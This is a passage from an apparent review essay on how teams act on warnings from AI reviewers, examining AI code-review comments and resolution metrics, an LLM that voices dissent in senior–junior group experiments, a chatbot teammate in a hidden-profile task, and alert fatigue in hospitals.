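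The table covers different tools, workplaces and measures, so it can't rank the tools. The measures can also mislead, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved just to clear it from the screen. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives another example. A program should reject any quantity that isn't positive, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. Someone reformats the line, so the comment now counts as outdated although nothing is fixed. The next change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later one fixes the problem completely, and then an edit elsewhere in the program lets zero through again. Similarly, boxes cleared from a fire exit on Monday may be back on Friday, after the manager has closed the complaint.

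To see how much this could matter, Alenezi constructed artificial histories of small programs containing 441 concerns. When a problem was still there, the measure based on changed lines classed it as resolved 72.9% of the time. A method that stopped checking after the first successful fix detected no recurrences. The alternative was to attach a test to each concern and rerun it whenever the code it depended on changed. This caught 80.4% of recurrences and wrongly classed a problem as resolved 11% of the time. Because the histories were artificial, the figures don't show how often real projects make these mistakes, but they are a good reason not to treat the 71% as repairs.

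Acting on an AI's comments also takes time. At the company with the 73.8% acceptance rate, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the AI reviewer. One project slowed down, while another took about half as long as before. Where reviews took longer, people may have been fixing real faults or sorting through trivial ones.

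### An AI that argues with the seniors

People can mostly ignore AI code reviewers in private, but an AI's objection in a meeting is public and might help a junior person who is afraid to voice doubts. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups used an online chat to choose whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Their instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and juniors towards an ambitious one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

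Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a gentle question or counterargument to the leading view after every eight messages. In the other 12, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

The table gives the estimated change in juniors' ratings on seven-point scales, compared with having no AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

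| Junior's rating | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 | −1.40* |
| Feeling marginalized | −0.53* | +0.96* |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Overall experience of the process | +0.89* | −1.08* |
| Influence on the group | +0.43 | −1.24* |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and less marginalized, but did not make them feel safer. One junior said the counterarguments "made the atmosphere more fluid". Passing on the junior's views worsened every measure in the table, even though it was meant to protect the juniors.

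Interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the AI hurt nobody when the argument was its own, but when the argument came from a junior, she watched her colleagues dismiss her opinion and couldn't say that it was hers. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait for its turn to speak, and the conversation might have moved on by then.

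Lee and colleagues report that the private channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 130 more characters (23%) than without AI but sent no more messages. The increase in characters was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the AI left decisions largely unchanged. The tasks had no right answer, so this doesn't show that the groups chose badly. The juniors were also arguing for the riskier option, whereas someone who reports a hazard is asking for more caution, and seniors whose job is to protect the company might listen to that more readily. With only 12 juniors in each version, the effect sizes are uncertain.

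Two earlier papers from the same laboratory add less evidence than they seem to. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction among both seniors and juniors in 12 groups, without significantly changing psychological safety. The juniors' average ratings with the AI match those in the 2026 paper to two decimal places, so this appears to be half of the same experiment. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described the private channel before the 2026 results came out. The researchers expected the channel to increase psychological safety, but in the experiment it decreased it.

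### An AI that knows what the team doesn't

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a right answer, which makes it possible to tell whether a team should have listened to the AI. It was a hidden-profile task much like Phlegar's, where members must pool what they know. In 81 teams, German-speaking students chose among four candidates for a pilot's job. Some teams had a chatbot called Alex, which the researchers introduced as a team member. The students knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

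| Team | What Alex knew | Teams that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | No chatbot | 28.0% |
| Three humans and Alex | Everything | 67.9% |
| Two humans and Alex | Only what the third human would have known | 28.6% |

The fully informed Alex more than doubled the success rate, but it wasn't much like a newcomer. It already had every fact the humans had, so it could recommend the right candidate and the team only had to agree. About 79% of these teams followed its advice.

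The partly informed Alex is closer to a real outsider, who knows something the others don't and lacks much of what they know. It recommended a wrong candidate because that candidate looked best on the facts it had. Only 41% of teams followed the advice, and teams trusted Alex less and questioned it more often. They were right to doubt the recommendation. They also discussed at length the facts that only Alex had, but didn't combine them with their own well enough to do better than humans alone. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one person had preferred the right candidate before the discussion began, so Alex's facts may not have changed any team's choice from wrong to right.

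Teams did no worse when the AI held the third set of facts than when a human did. This is mildly encouraging for AI reviewers, although the human members weren't newcomers, and two people have less to coordinate than three. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared. A current system might ask the others what they knew before recommending anyone.

An AI safety reviewer with a partial view could avoid Alex's problem by reporting facts before conclusions. "The emergency exit in room A jams" is useful even if the reviewer doesn't know about the other rooms. If the reviewer starts with "Choose room C" and that turns out to be wrong, the team may lose interest in the jammed exit as well.

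### More warnings than anyone can read

Hospitals have long experience with software that warns too often. Most of their alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, such as a list of drugs that interact badly. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of the research, staff overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant.

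That works out at about 44 useless alerts and four useful ones. A perfect doctor would override the useless ones, 92% of the total, and act on the other four. A doctor who overrode the same share without reading them would, on average, miss more than three of the four useful ones. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the general point that people who override an alert aren't necessarily tired or careless, since the alert may be a duplicate or concern a known exception. It recommends monitoring the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients, instead of relying on a single override rate.

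Too many alerts can wear down even judgement that starts out good. This is another case of habituation, here caused by the source of the warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing staff to miss important alerts.

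A team with limited time can end up fixing fewer hazards when it receives more warnings, even if some of the additional ones are right. Suppose a team can check 20 warnings a week. If the AI sends only the 20 it rates most likely to be real, and 12 are, the team can fix 12 hazards. If it sends 100, of which 30 are real, and the team checks 20 at random, the team will find about six, half as many as before. The medical centre sensibly withdrew its system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

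There is still little evidence about AI alerts in particular. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. About 32% resisted AI alerts, 27% tended to trust them too much and 41% fell in between. Alert fatigue had the strongest link with intending to override alerts. The nurses who resisted also felt the least psychologically safe, perhaps because acting on an alert can mean questioning a doctor's order. If so, fear of speaking up can block an AI's warning as it does a newcomer's, but only after the warning has been given, when a nurse has to act on it. The survey measured intentions only once, so it can't show what caused them or what nurses actually do.

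More accurate AI alerts might create the opposite problem. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, based on interviews with junior doctors in Australia, suggests that busy staff could accept such alerts automatically because they are usually right. A ward could then have a low override rate even though its staff were not thinking about the warnings.

Software developers describe a similar strain from the growing volume of AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected blog posts and online discussions in which developers said that a heavier load made them skim and lose motivation. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the developers disagreed about whether AI reviewers catch important faults or mostly add noise. The paper's own GitHub data are more encouraging. Between mid-2025 and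 early 2026, the share of merged AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% towards the rate for human-written code, which held steady at about 14%. Another study cited in the paper found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both findings could be true, because a recorded review can be just a quick glance.

### An AI reviewer compared with a newcomer

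A human newcomer may keep a concern to herself to protect her reputation or her job. An AI reviewer has no career to risk, so it reports what it finds unless it is instructed to hold back. This largely removes the second of the three steps as an obstacle but makes the third harder, because the AI's warning arrives with dozens of others and lacks the weight that an authentic dissenter gains by taking a risk.

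The AI also has no standing of its own. People who would feel rude ignoring a new colleague can leave its comment unanswered, as most developers on GitHub did. Several participants in the experiment by Lee and colleagues said they might have paid more attention if they had thought a person wrote the messages. A human newcomer can also gain standing over time, as Stephen Bolsin did at Bristol. An AI agent that starts every session anew gets a fresh view of the work, but it keeps no record of having been right, and the people who work with it remember its false alarms.

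AI and human reviewers also phrase their concerns differently. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, 88% of AI comments on human-written code named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of human comments. Human reviewers often asked why the author had done something, much as the new employee might ask why there are boxes in front of the fire exit. A question lets the insider supply a fact the reviewer lacks, such as that an apparent mistake was a deliberate design decision. AI agents could ask questions too, but someone would have to answer them.

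An AI can keep repeating an ignored warning without getting discouraged, but repetition adds to the overload. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each member of a group for a short reply to the AI's point before a vote. Some hospitals already require a written reason for overriding the most serious alerts, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this has proved feasible at single sites. A required reply makes a warning harder to overlook, and the reasons people give would help show whether they understood it. If every minor comment needed a reply, staff would soon type anything to dismiss the box, so an organization would have to reserve the rule for the few warnings that could prevent serious harm.
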